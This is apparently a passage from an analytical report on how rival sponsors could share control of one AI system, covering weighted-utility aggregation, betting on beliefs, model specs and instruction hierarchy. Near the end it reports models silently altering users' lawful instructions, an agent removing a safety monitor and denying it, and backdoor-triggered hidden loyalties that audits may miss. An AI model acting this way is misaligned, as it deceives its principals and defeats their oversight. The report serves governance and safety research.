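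In this work, each sponsor is a principal, meaning a party on whose behalf the system acts. Each principal has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much that principal values it. A policy specifies what the system will do after anything it might observe.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic answer in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group, and the group itself, chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. With two principals, it is

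*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂.

This lets co-owners negotiate the weights once and leave the rest to the system. If A's weight is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, an hour of computing that is worth 10 to A and 14 to B goes to A, because its weighted value is 6 for A and 5.6 for B. But utilities have no natural unit, and a sponsor that doubled all its stated utilities would have the same influence as if it had doubled its weight. The sponsors therefore have to agree on the scales as well as the weights.

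Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) call this rather restrictive in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, since much disagreement comes from different beliefs rather than different values. A and B, for example, would both hate to release a deceptive model, but they disagree about whether they have one.

### Weights that follow the evidence

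Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, let the principals hold different beliefs and look for a Pareto-optimal policy. This is a policy that nobody can improve for one principal without making it worse for another, when each judges by its own beliefs. They prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, the system always picks the action that maximises

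*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o* | *a*) × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o* | *a*) × *E*₂.

- *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights. Neither is negative, and they add up to 1.
- *o* is everything the system has observed so far, and *a* is everything it has done.
- *P*₁(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the first principal's original beliefs gave to those observations, given those actions. *P*₂(*o* | *a*) is the same for the second.
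- *E*₁ is the utility that the first principal would expect from the action under consideration. It depends on that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the system has seen, and on the system following the policy from then on. *E*₂ is the second principal's equivalent.

The system uses each sponsor's own beliefs to work out what is good for that sponsor, so it needs no beliefs of its own about the facts. It multiplies each sponsor's weight by the probability that sponsor gave to what happened, so the better forecaster gains influence over everything the system does later. The result extends to more than two sponsors.

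A system can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, which gives each principal the average of what it would expect from each policy. The set of achievable expected utilities is therefore convex, meaning that it has no dents. At any point on the set's outer edge, a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives a pair of weights. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the utilities that the two principals expect at the start.

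The weighted sum equals the expected utility in an imaginary world with a hidden coin that lands heads with probability *w*₁. If it lands heads, the world works as the first principal believes and only that principal's utility counts; if it lands tails, the same holds for the second. An ordinary planner that is uncertain about the coin will therefore find the Pareto-optimal policy. As observations arrive, the planner updates its odds on the coin by Bayes' rule, which multiplies them by *P*₁(*o* | *a*) / *P*₂(*o* | *a*), and these odds are the shifting weights. If the principals share the same beliefs, the ratio is always 1, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's fixed sum is correct.

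### A bet about a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

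No robot with fixed weights can offer it. If Alice's weight is *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). The robot splits the cake whenever *r* is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives all of it to the same person whatever the cake's colour. When *r* is exactly one third or two thirds, the robot may choose either option, but one owner still expects no more than 20.

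If the shifting weights start equal, a red cake moves them to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and the robot gives her the whole cake. The rule turns only some disagreements into bets. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the weight of whoever was right would rise to 0.6, and the robot would still split the cake. Both would prefer this because each would expect only 18 from betting.

The weights can become very unequal after several observations. If A and B start with equal weights and three independent observations each favour A's beliefs by 9 to 1, A's weight becomes 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, times B's. The system would then choose to give A something worth 1 over giving B something worth 700.

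Small disagreements can have the same effect over enough observations. Suppose A expects 2% of jobs to fail and B expects 1%. If 20 of the first 1,000 jobs fail, A leads by about 50 to 1. A busy system might run that many jobs in a few minutes. A sponsor that gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight.

### Computing time for A and B

To apply the rule, suppose A and B put their new model into limited service while an outside auditor checks whether it behaves worse when nothing suggests it is being tested. A puts the chance of a clean audit at 90%, and B at 40%. After the audit, the system must divide its spare computing time each month between A's software customers and B's hospitals. Each sponsor values all of a month's spare time at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, as with the cake.

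If the starting weights are equal, a clean audit changes them to 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. A then holds 69% of the total, which is above two thirds, so it gets all the computing time. If the auditor finds cheating, the weights become 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, and B gets all the computing time. A expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 a month from this policy, but B expects only 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 it would get from an even split, so B should refuse the policy even though it is Pareto-optimal.

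Pareto-optimality is a weak requirement. A policy that serves one sponsor and ignores the other also meets it, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work. The sponsors still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each needs to do better than it would without a deal.

Starting weights of 8 for A and 9 for B would work here. A clean audit changes them to 7.2 and 3.6, a ratio of exactly 2 to 1, so giving A everything scores the same as splitting the time. The theorem allows either, so the agreement has to break the tie, perhaps by alternating between the two monthly. A then expects 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, and B expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22. By their own estimates, both do better than with an even split.

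If the auditor finds cheating, B wins computing time on the model, but the sponsors may be afraid to use the model and want to switch it off. B should therefore ask for its winnings in something that would keep its value, such as time on the older model.

The prize is also unrelated to the question being forecast. B loses hospital time only because it made the worse forecast, since a clean audit does not make software more valuable or patients less ill. The triggers in the previous section can also move control after a test, but the sponsors choose each of those consequences individually, whereas this rule changes who gets priority in every later decision.

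### The experiment on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small system that follows the rule. They used the hidden-coin construction to turn the two principals' views into a single planning problem, then solved it with point-based value iteration. This standard method works out good actions for a sample of possible beliefs, here 331, rather than for every one.

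The test environment was FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid. The first principal wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed every move would go as intended. The second wanted it to reach a different goal and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent the wrong way.

When the ice was not slippery, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successful moves, it turned and went to the first principal's goal. This fits the theory, because under the second principal's beliefs eight successes in a row had a probability of only 0.8⁸, about 17%, which shifts the odds toward the first principal by roughly 6 to 1. When the ice was slippery, the first move went wrong. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to the second principal's goal.

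Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would view its prospects at each position, by running 100 simulations from there under that principal's beliefs. On the firm ice, the losing principal remained hopeful until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. On the slippery ice, they collapsed after one move. Desai and colleagues recognise that a principal in this situation may be tempted to stop cooperating.

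The experiment confirms little more than that the method does what the theorem predicts. Both principals' beliefs were simple and known in advance, and the agent could see exactly where it was. NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, published the referees' reports. They included requests for more varied tests and a complaint that the method was not really reinforcement learning, because the agent calculated its actions from models it already had and learned nothing from rewards. One referee called the work "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal outcome, because they often prefer a fairer one.

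### Keeping the loser in the deal

Critch and Russell suggest that open bets could make contracts more attractive if the sponsors remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. This condition is hard to meet. A sponsor that is behind by 729 to 1 can expect to lose almost every later conflict, so it has little to gain by staying, yet it may still control data, staff or computers that the project needs. If A foresees that B will leave after losing, A has little reason to rely on B's promise to accept a loss, and the bet may never happen. Technical barriers can make leaving harder, but they don't make the loser willing to cooperate.

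The theorem also assumes that the principals remain passive after designing the system. Real sponsors vote, retrain the model and reopen negotiations. They can also influence whether their own predictions come true. For example, B has bet that the auditor will find cheating, so it could have its engineers write prompts that provoke cheating. Critch and Russell leave active principals to future work.

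### Honest beliefs and honest evidence

Another assumption is that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A theorem by Robert Aumann shows that two people who started with the same beliefs cannot disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge between them, so persistent disagreement requires different starting beliefs. But rivals often disagree because one has seen something the other has not. If A runs the servers and is eager to bet on a clean audit, B should consider that A may already know what the logs show. Critch suggests that a player might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information, but leaves open how the two would settle the amount.

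Beliefs are also easy to misstate. Suppose the robot asks Alice and Bob what they believe, and Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the odds are 0.5 to 0.1 in her favour and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the odds are 0.5 to 0.9 against her, but she keeps 36% of the weight, which is enough to make the robot split the cake. By their true beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18. Bob can also gain at Alice's expense by misstating his beliefs in the same way.

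| | Bob is honest | Bob claims to be unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice claims to be unsure | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Each does better by lying, whatever the other does. If both lie, the weights never change and they go back to splitting the cake. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each follows their own interest and both end up worse off than if both had told the truth.

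One of the NIPS referees argued the opposite, that the rule removes the incentive to cheat because a principal benefits from supplying a model that fits reality. This is partly right. An honest report maximises the expected logarithm of a principal's weight, so a liar tends to end up with less weight over a long series of observations. But as the cake example shows, a principal can gain by lying when a few large decisions matter most. Critch also warns that players may exaggerate how well they could do without a deal, or how strongly the system's decisions affect them.

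The operator has a further advantage because it can influence what the system observes. The formula counts every observation, including ones unrelated to the sponsors' dispute. If A forecasts routine software jobs slightly better than B does, A can send the system many of them and gain weight that it later uses against B's hospitals. A could also send the same audit result through three channels. A clean audit should be counted once, which multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Wrongly treating the three reports as independent would multiply the odds by about 11.

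### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even if Alice and Bob are honest and keep their word, it is not clear that anyone should build the robot they want. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that unanimous preferences carry no moral weight when people hold them for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life, and the rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Everyone is in favour, but one group or the other must be wrong about what the bridge will do.

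A and B could easily support the same decision for conflicting reasons. A might support a launch because it expects the model to dominate the software market and use all the computers, while B supports it because it expects the model to sell badly and leave the computers free for hospitals. A unanimous board vote would hide this conflict, and the result would leave one of them very disappointed.

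Gilboa and colleagues use the example of a duel. Each gentleman values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If each is 85% sure that he will win, both prefer to fight. But their chances can't add up to 170%, and no shared estimate would make them both want the duel.

The cake example has the same problem. Alice and Bob together expect 54 from the bet, but whatever the colour, one will get 30 and the other nothing. Splitting the cake would give them 40 in total. If it makes sense to add their utilities, the bet is certain to give them less in total than splitting the cake, and anyone who knows both their beliefs can see this in advance.

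Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group must follow its members' unanimous preference only when they agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its beliefs must be a weighted sum of their beliefs. With equal weights, the robot would assign red and green equal probability, value the bet at 15 for each owner, and split the cake. The system would have a single set of beliefs, and a sponsor would lose no influence for making a bad forecast.

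One reply is that Critch and Russell are trying to solve a different problem. They want rivals to share a system instead of racing to build two, and each side may sign an agreement it values at 27 when it would refuse one it values at 20. Mongin's criticism applies to an outside observer who judges what is best for a group, and he separates this from what people may decide for themselves. On this view, A and B are entitled to gamble with their own property. The reply is much weaker if the loss falls on B's patients, or on the citizens of a state whose ministers were overconfident.

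*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a compromise. It accepts a deal if everyone affected wants it and would still want it if they all shared some single belief, even one that none of them holds. For example, Agnes has an idea for a company and thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but she cannot face risking her own million dollars. Barry thinks the chance is 30%, but he doesn't mind risk and will invest for half the profit. The deal makes sense under either belief because it moves the risk to Barry, who can bear it. The cake bet fails because Alice would need the probability of red to be above two thirds and Bob would need it to be below one third. The deal over A and B's computing time also fails, because A would need the chance of a clean audit to be above 80% and B would need it to be below 50%.

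This test is attractive to co-owners because an outsider can apply it without knowing what either sponsor really believes. But its inventors acknowledge a loophole. If the parties add a scenario in which the deal brings everyone eternal bliss, some shared belief will justify almost any deal. Sponsors of a powerful AI system could easily write such a scenario, so a regulator would have to limit which scenarios count.

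Even when unanimity is restricted to shared beliefs, people can agree on something that their combined evidence contradicts. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even. A person who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other ball was probably black. If both say odd, both must have drawn white, so the number is even and their unanimous opinion is wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the condition proposed by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which can force a group to follow preferences that all its members would abandon if they pooled their private information. A and B should therefore compare evidence before they bet or average anything.

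### Limiting how much a sponsor can lose

A minimum weight for each sponsor is a natural remedy, but it does nothing if set too low. If the robot can only split the cake or give it all to one person, a minimum of 25% can still leave the loser with no cake, because the other person can hold 75% of the weight and the robot gives everything to anyone with more than two thirds. It is safer to guarantee each sponsor a share of what the system produces.

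To see the value lost to a guarantee, suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere and a share *x* is worth 50*x* − 20*x*². None, half and all of the cake are then worth the same as before. Alice and Bob are still 90% sure of opposite colours.

| Guaranteed share | Winner gets | Loser gets | Each expects in advance | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 27 | 30 |
| 10% | 28.8 | 4.8 | 26.4 | 33.6 |
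| 20% | 27.2 | 9.2 | 25.4 | 36.4 |
| 30% | 25.2 | 13.2 | 24 | 38.4 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A 20% guarantee lowers each sponsor's own estimate of its payoff by 1.6 but raises their actual combined payoff by 6.4. If the loser could get 8 by walking out, a 20% guarantee would also be enough to keep the loser in the deal, while a 10% guarantee would not.

Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, study share prices in a market with this kind of limit. The traders have different beliefs, and no trader can be left in a position where they would rather leave for good. The traders' weights still shift as events unfold, but nobody's consumption falls to zero. Without the limit, traders with wrong beliefs would eventually lose everything to those with correct ones.

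Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, give a more general argument for restricting such bets. They prove that when traders disagree, a deal that is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs, and leaves each of them with something, is not Pareto-optimal whatever the true probabilities are. But they also show that no restriction helps in every case. In one example, one cautious trader puts the chance of an event at 60% and another puts it at 40%. Forcing them to share equally makes both better off only if the true chance is between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, the trader whose estimate was closer to the truth would have done better with the bet.

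Floors have other drawbacks. The formula uses B's beliefs to calculate B's interests, so a guaranteed weight means B's mistakes keep influencing decisions along with its goals. That could be serious if B wrongly thinks a dangerous model is safe. A sponsor at its floor also can't lose any more weight for bad forecasts, so it may start making wild ones in the hope of gaining weight by luck.

A and B could instead limit how quickly the weights move. If each quarter's evidence could shift the odds by at most a factor of 2, three bad quarters would leave B behind by 8 to 1 instead of 729 to 1, giving B time to correct its beliefs or challenge the evidence. They could also count only a short list of observations that an outside auditor has checked. This would make manipulation harder, but the sponsors would have to decide in advance which observations matter, as they do when they write a trigger.

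Money may be the best way to settle such a bet. Suppose Alice and Bob always split the cake and bet a sum worth 10 to each of them on its colour. Each expects 20 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 28, which is more than the 27 they expect from betting the cake. The cake also still goes where it is worth most. Critch and Russell's robot could not offer this because it had only cake to give. Companies can usually pay each other, so they have little reason to gamble with control of an AI system. A government that cares about something no payment can replace may have more reason to gamble, but it would also be more likely to break the deal if it lost.

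### From the formula to a working system

The theorem is far from how developers train large models today. After pretraining and reinforcement learning, a model contains no separate list of A's and B's beliefs, and no utility function for either. To follow the rule exactly, the model would need a probability from each sponsor for every possible observation, a value for every outcome, a complete memory, and enough computing power to plan for everything that might happen. Critch notes how hard it is to specify even one person's utility function to a machine.

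Sponsors could still use part of the idea without training it into a model. Before each release, they could record their forecasts on a few important questions and have an auditor score them. A formula could then use the scores to adjust the next year's shares of computing time, with a minimum share for each sponsor and a limit on how quickly shares can change. The model would only need instructions about whose request comes first when the computers are full, and ordinary scheduling software could handle much of that.

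A and B have one audit to bet on and many decisions to share afterwards, so they would probably do better to keep their weights fixed and, if they want to bet on the audit, to bet cash after exchanging evidence. If the exchange brings their beliefs together, they will have nothing left to bet on. A would have to show B the logs, and B would have to explain exactly why its engineers are suspicious. Neither will like doing this.

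## Written instructions for the AI when its owners conflict

Developers steer today's models by writing a specification and training the model to follow it, not by giving it a utility function. A and B therefore have to put whatever they agree about priorities in writing. The best-documented specification is OpenAI's Model Spec, which suits a product with one owner at the top but offers little help when a model has two.

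### How a model learns whom to obey

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. A small set of root-level rules ranks highest. These rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in conversation. System instructions from OpenAI come next, then those of developers (the companies that build products on the model), then those of users. Guidelines are the weakest, and a user can override one without mentioning it. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Web pages, quoted documents and the output of other software have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some.

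When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) includes a test case in which a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The correct reply is one haiku, because the developer's instruction has higher authority than the user's.

Once this order is written down, developers still have to train the model to follow it, using conversations that contain conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* introduces a dataset for this training. When the model is in use, the application around it labels each message with its source, and the model has to accept the label without verifying it.

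In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is good judgement in situations that the instructions don't address. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

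Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

### Two owners at the same level

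Suppose rival owners A and B both instruct their model as developers. Under OpenAI's October 2025 specification, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level. That works for one person who changes their mind, but between rivals it lets whoever wrote last prevail. Each owner could have a script repeat its instruction every minute, and the system would keep switching between them. If the owners instead wrote their conflicting wishes into the specification as root rules, the model should do nothing, because inaction is the default when two root principles conflict. Placing A one level above B would resolve the conflict, but B would then have only the authority of A's customer.

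The labels are another weakness. If A runs the servers, A's software controls how B's messages reach the model. It could pass them on as quoted text, which has no authority, and B would notice only that the model ignored them. Developers who use OpenAI's models may not know that OpenAI has inserted a system message. Co-owners should each be able to read everything the model receives. They should also sign their instructions digitally, and software that both have inspected should check the signatures.

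Making an AI faithful to human intent doesn't help until someone has decided which humans it should follow. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats this as a separate source of misalignment. A system can perform almost perfectly and hide nothing, yet still be misaligned because it serves one group of principals at the expense of another. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem as well as an engineering one. A and B will therefore still have to negotiate, even if the AI is better trained.

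The October 2026 edition has a new section on supporting oversight, correction and shutdown, but two owners can disagree about those as well. If A starts to retrain the model after a bad week and B calls the retraining sabotage, both are exercising human oversight. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. That may make little difference in OpenAI's own products. In a shared system, it could let A tell the model to ignore side effects on B, so co-owners should put the rule against harming either of them at a level that neither can override alone.

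Rival owners probably need more detailed instructions for their AI than a single owner does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people could not debate the limits and would leave those decisions to the model. OpenAI's staff also found that they could often agree once they had written down the tradeoffs precisely. A and B have less in common than colleagues do, but precise wording would at least show them where they disagree.

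### Five defaults

The specification also needs a default for the system to follow until the owners settle a conflict. Suppose engineers find a security flaw in the servers A and B share on a Friday evening. A instructs the system to install the fix at once, which would interrupt the hospitals' service for an hour. B instructs it to keep the service running and wait until Monday to install the fix. A and B have equal authority over maintenance.

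| Default | What the system does on Friday | Who gains from provoking a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | Installs nothing and, read literally, stops serving the hospitals too | The owner that loses less from a stoppage |
| Continue the last agreed task | Keeps serving the hospitals with the flaw in place | The owner that likes the current arrangement |
| Take the more cautious instruction | Depends on whether attackers or interruptions are the greater danger | The owner that can best present its wishes as safety |
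| Ask a named third party | Waits for an answer, then follows it | The owner that would lose under the ordinary rules |
| Act only within each owner's area | Fixes the servers that A controls and leaves B's alone | The owner that can push costs across the boundary |

If the AI refuses to act whenever its owners' instructions conflict, either owner can block the other. Owner A could halt any hospital job by contradicting owner B, then ask for something in return for withdrawing the objection. Refusal is much safer as a default for actions the system has not yet begun, especially irreversible ones such as publishing the weights.

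Continuing the last agreed task avoids that kind of sabotage. But as with other deadlock fallbacks, an owner that prefers the fallback can just wait. The system also needs a register of the tasks both owners approved, or they will argue about which came last. An expiry date on each task puts some pressure on both owners to reach a new agreement.

Telling the AI to choose the more cautious option works when the options lie on one scale, such as how many people may use a new version. Friday's options don't lie on one scale, because A can cite the danger from attackers and B the danger to patients. The model would have to decide which danger is worse, in effect casting the deciding vote. If the owners rank the dangers in advance, the model only has to apply their ranking. Even then, B would win most of these conflicts because its business tolerates delay better than A's, and A would learn to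 describe its commercial plans as safety measures.

A third party can weigh the particular case, if someone competent is available outside working hours. The cost of asking determines how often the owners will do so. Suppose that a favourable answer is worth 10 to B, that B has a 25% chance of getting one, and that each question costs each owner 2. B gains 0.5 on average by asking, so it will ask even when it expects to lose. If the loser pays both owners' costs, B has a 25% chance of gaining 10 and a 75% chance of losing 4, so it loses 0.5 on average by asking.

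Separate areas prevent most conflicts because neither owner has any say over the other's routine work, but conflicts can still arise where the areas meet. A could slow the shared network by running enormous jobs in its own area, or describe a hospital billing tool as ordinary software. On Friday, an attacker who got in through B's unrepaired servers might reach A's.

No single default suits every decision, but the owners can combine them. A short specification for A and B might read:

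- Follow each owner's instructions within that owner's area, as the register defines it.
- On shared matters, act only on instructions that both owners have signed. Until they sign a new one, continue the last signed task for up to 30 days, then wind it down.
- If continuing would cause a harm on the agreed list, ask the independent duty engineer. If no answer comes within two hours, take the emergency step on the list.
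- Never begin anything irreversible that only one owner has signed, and never have another program do what these rules forbid.
- Report every conflict to both owners at the same time and in the same words.

If the list of harms includes known security flaws, the duty engineer would decide on Friday night whether to install the fix.

### A protocol for agents with different owners

A and B could each use an agent that takes orders only from its owner, and settle conflicts between the agents, instead of sharing one model that must obey both. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a protocol designed for this situation. It points out that the two common standards for connecting AI agents to tools and to each other assume a single person or organisation is in charge. In its example, two engineers' coding agents edit the same files, one to fix a security bug and the other to remove duplicated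 code. Neither agent reports to the other, so one may overwrite the other's work, or the merged result may look plausible but be wrong.

In MPAC's stricter mode, an agent must announce what it plans to do and which resources it will touch before it proposes or makes a change. A coordinating program compares the plans. If two clash, it issues a report identifying the parties and the type and severity of the conflict, which each agent can accept or dispute. Only people with the necessary authority, or an arbiter named in advance, can resolve the conflict. If nobody does so in time, the protocol freezes the part in dispute and lets other work continue. Qian and colleagues recommend that separate organisations require the coordinator's approval before any change takes effect.

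They tested versions in two programming languages and ran seven live demonstrations with agents based on Anthropic's Claude. The tests included 66 attempts to get around the rules. In a timed comparison, three agents reviewed code in 27 seconds, compared with 132 seconds when they took turns and a human coordinated them. The time lost to coordination fell from 69 seconds to 3, while the agents spent about as long as before on their own decisions. Any system that let the agents work simultaneously would probably have achieved part of this gain.

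This is good evidence that the software works, but weaker evidence that rivals could rely on it. An agent that announces its plans also reveals them to a competitor. An owner that wants to block a change can announce an overlapping plan, dispute the conflict report and wait for the freeze. Whoever runs the coordinator also decides the order in which changes count, so A and B would want a neutral host.

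### Changing the text

At OpenAI, anyone on the staff can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from many departments approve the final version. If they disagree, the company can settle the matter because they all work for it. Co-owners have no shared employer to do this, so they need a formal procedure for approving changes. They also have to decide which changes must go through it, because a board that had to approve every line would take too long.

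Under MacAskill's plan, in the draft treaty that Forethought published, setting constraints on the AI's specification is a major decision, and the details within them are ordinary business. His example of a constraint is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. This wording leaves out companies, although the project would hire at least one to build the model. Because the United States would control ordinary decisions, a model that faithfully carried them out would often do what Washington wanted without being disloyal to anyone. The ban on loyalty therefore protects the other members only as far as the list of major decisions does.

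After the owners agree on new wording, the model still has to learn it. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. In the meantime, the owners can put the new rule in a system message, but leftover copies of the old rule may interfere. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects whose instruction files asked for one convention while the existing code used another, and had agents from Anthropic and OpenAI add a feature to each. Without further guidance, 90% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Anthropic's agent pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway. When Wu added one sentence giving the code precedence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%.

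An amendment should state which text prevails, and the owners should remove the old version everywhere instead of relying on the model to recognise that it is obsolete. Before signing, they can test both versions on past conflicts and review every case where the model's behaviour changes. Urgent amendments need a faster process. Either owner might be allowed to add a restriction for two weeks, but not to renew it immediately or add a new permission.

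### Does the model follow the text?

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest edition, it may accidentally teach something else, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe tested six models' compliance with the Spec, using 596 prompts that covered 225 of its points. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, the highest of the six. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view because the Spec is broad and they used few prompts, on average fewer than three per point. A model that breaks a rule 60% of the time would still pass all three tests about 6% of the time. The prompts were also mostly simple, everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model. Co-owners would need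 hundreds of prompts on the few rules that govern conflicts between them. They should also use an independent grader, since OpenAI's evaluation used one of its own models for grading.

A model can also change an instruction without telling anyone. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 43% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, compared with an average of 6% for the other 13 models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted to substituting its own judgement in about three-quarters of cases. In a shared system, this behaviour would badly damage trust between the owners. If the model quietly softened a term that A had negotiated with one of B's hospitals, A would suspect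 B of tampering with the model, and the altered contract alone could not show whether A was right.

### Hidden loyalty

A model has a hidden loyalty if it favours one party in ways that the others did not agree to and cannot easily see. Someone with access to the training data could cause this deliberately by adding examples in which the model helps that party. The model might favour that party only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and behave impartially otherwise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) surveys how AI agents fail, and includes both such backdoor triggers and records too poor for investigators to reconstruct what happened.

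Audits are quite good at finding crude favouritism. An auditor could write 100 disputes in which both sides have equally good claims, assign the names A and B at random, and ask the model to choose. A neutral model would side with A about 50 times, and fewer than one audit in 500 would show it doing so 65 times or more. Randomising the names isn't always enough, because a model might recognise A from its writing style or its interest in software. Auditors can also read the training records, if the operator kept complete ones, and compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the model in service is the one they examined.

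A loyalty with a rare or secret trigger is much harder to find. If it appears in one request in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 typical requests has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If it depends on a secret phrase, ordinary testing may never find it. Researchers can look for signs of a concealed goal in a model's internal workings, but as of 2026 finding no signs does not prove that the model has no such goal.

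Asking the model is not reliable either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Syed and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model states may not be the process that produced its answer. The October 2026 Spec instructs models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. This would help auditors if every model obeyed, but B's original worry was that the co-owned model might not.

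Since audits can miss a loyalty already trained into the model, A and B should try to prevent one from being trained in. Both should be able to inspect all the training data, and neither should be able to start a training run without the other's engineers present. Each could also give the auditor tests that the other has never seen. A would have to let B's staff watch it use its most valuable methods, which it will resist, but if it refuses, B will have to trust A's account of what the model learned.

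## Custody of the weights, the computers and the power to stop

If the weights are on A's servers, A can copy them within hours, even if B has a contractual right to inspect every training run and veto every release. B would then have a strong legal claim, but a court may need months to act on it. Co-owners therefore need to agree on who physically holds each part of the system as well as who owns it. Two joint ventures illustrate the difference between holding and owning. The first designed chips, so it is only an analogy for AI, while the second runs one of the world's most widely used recommendation algorithms.

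### The seal at Arm China

In 2018 Arm, a British chip designer owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, sold a majority stake in its Chinese business, keeping 47.3%. The private equity firm Hopu held 36%, according to Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On*. In June 2020 Arm China's board voted to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu, after an investigation found that he had failed to disclose conflicts of interest, TechNode (2022) reported. SemiAnalysis' *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century* reports a 7 to 1 vote and says Wu had offered Arm China's customers discounts if they invested in his own firm.

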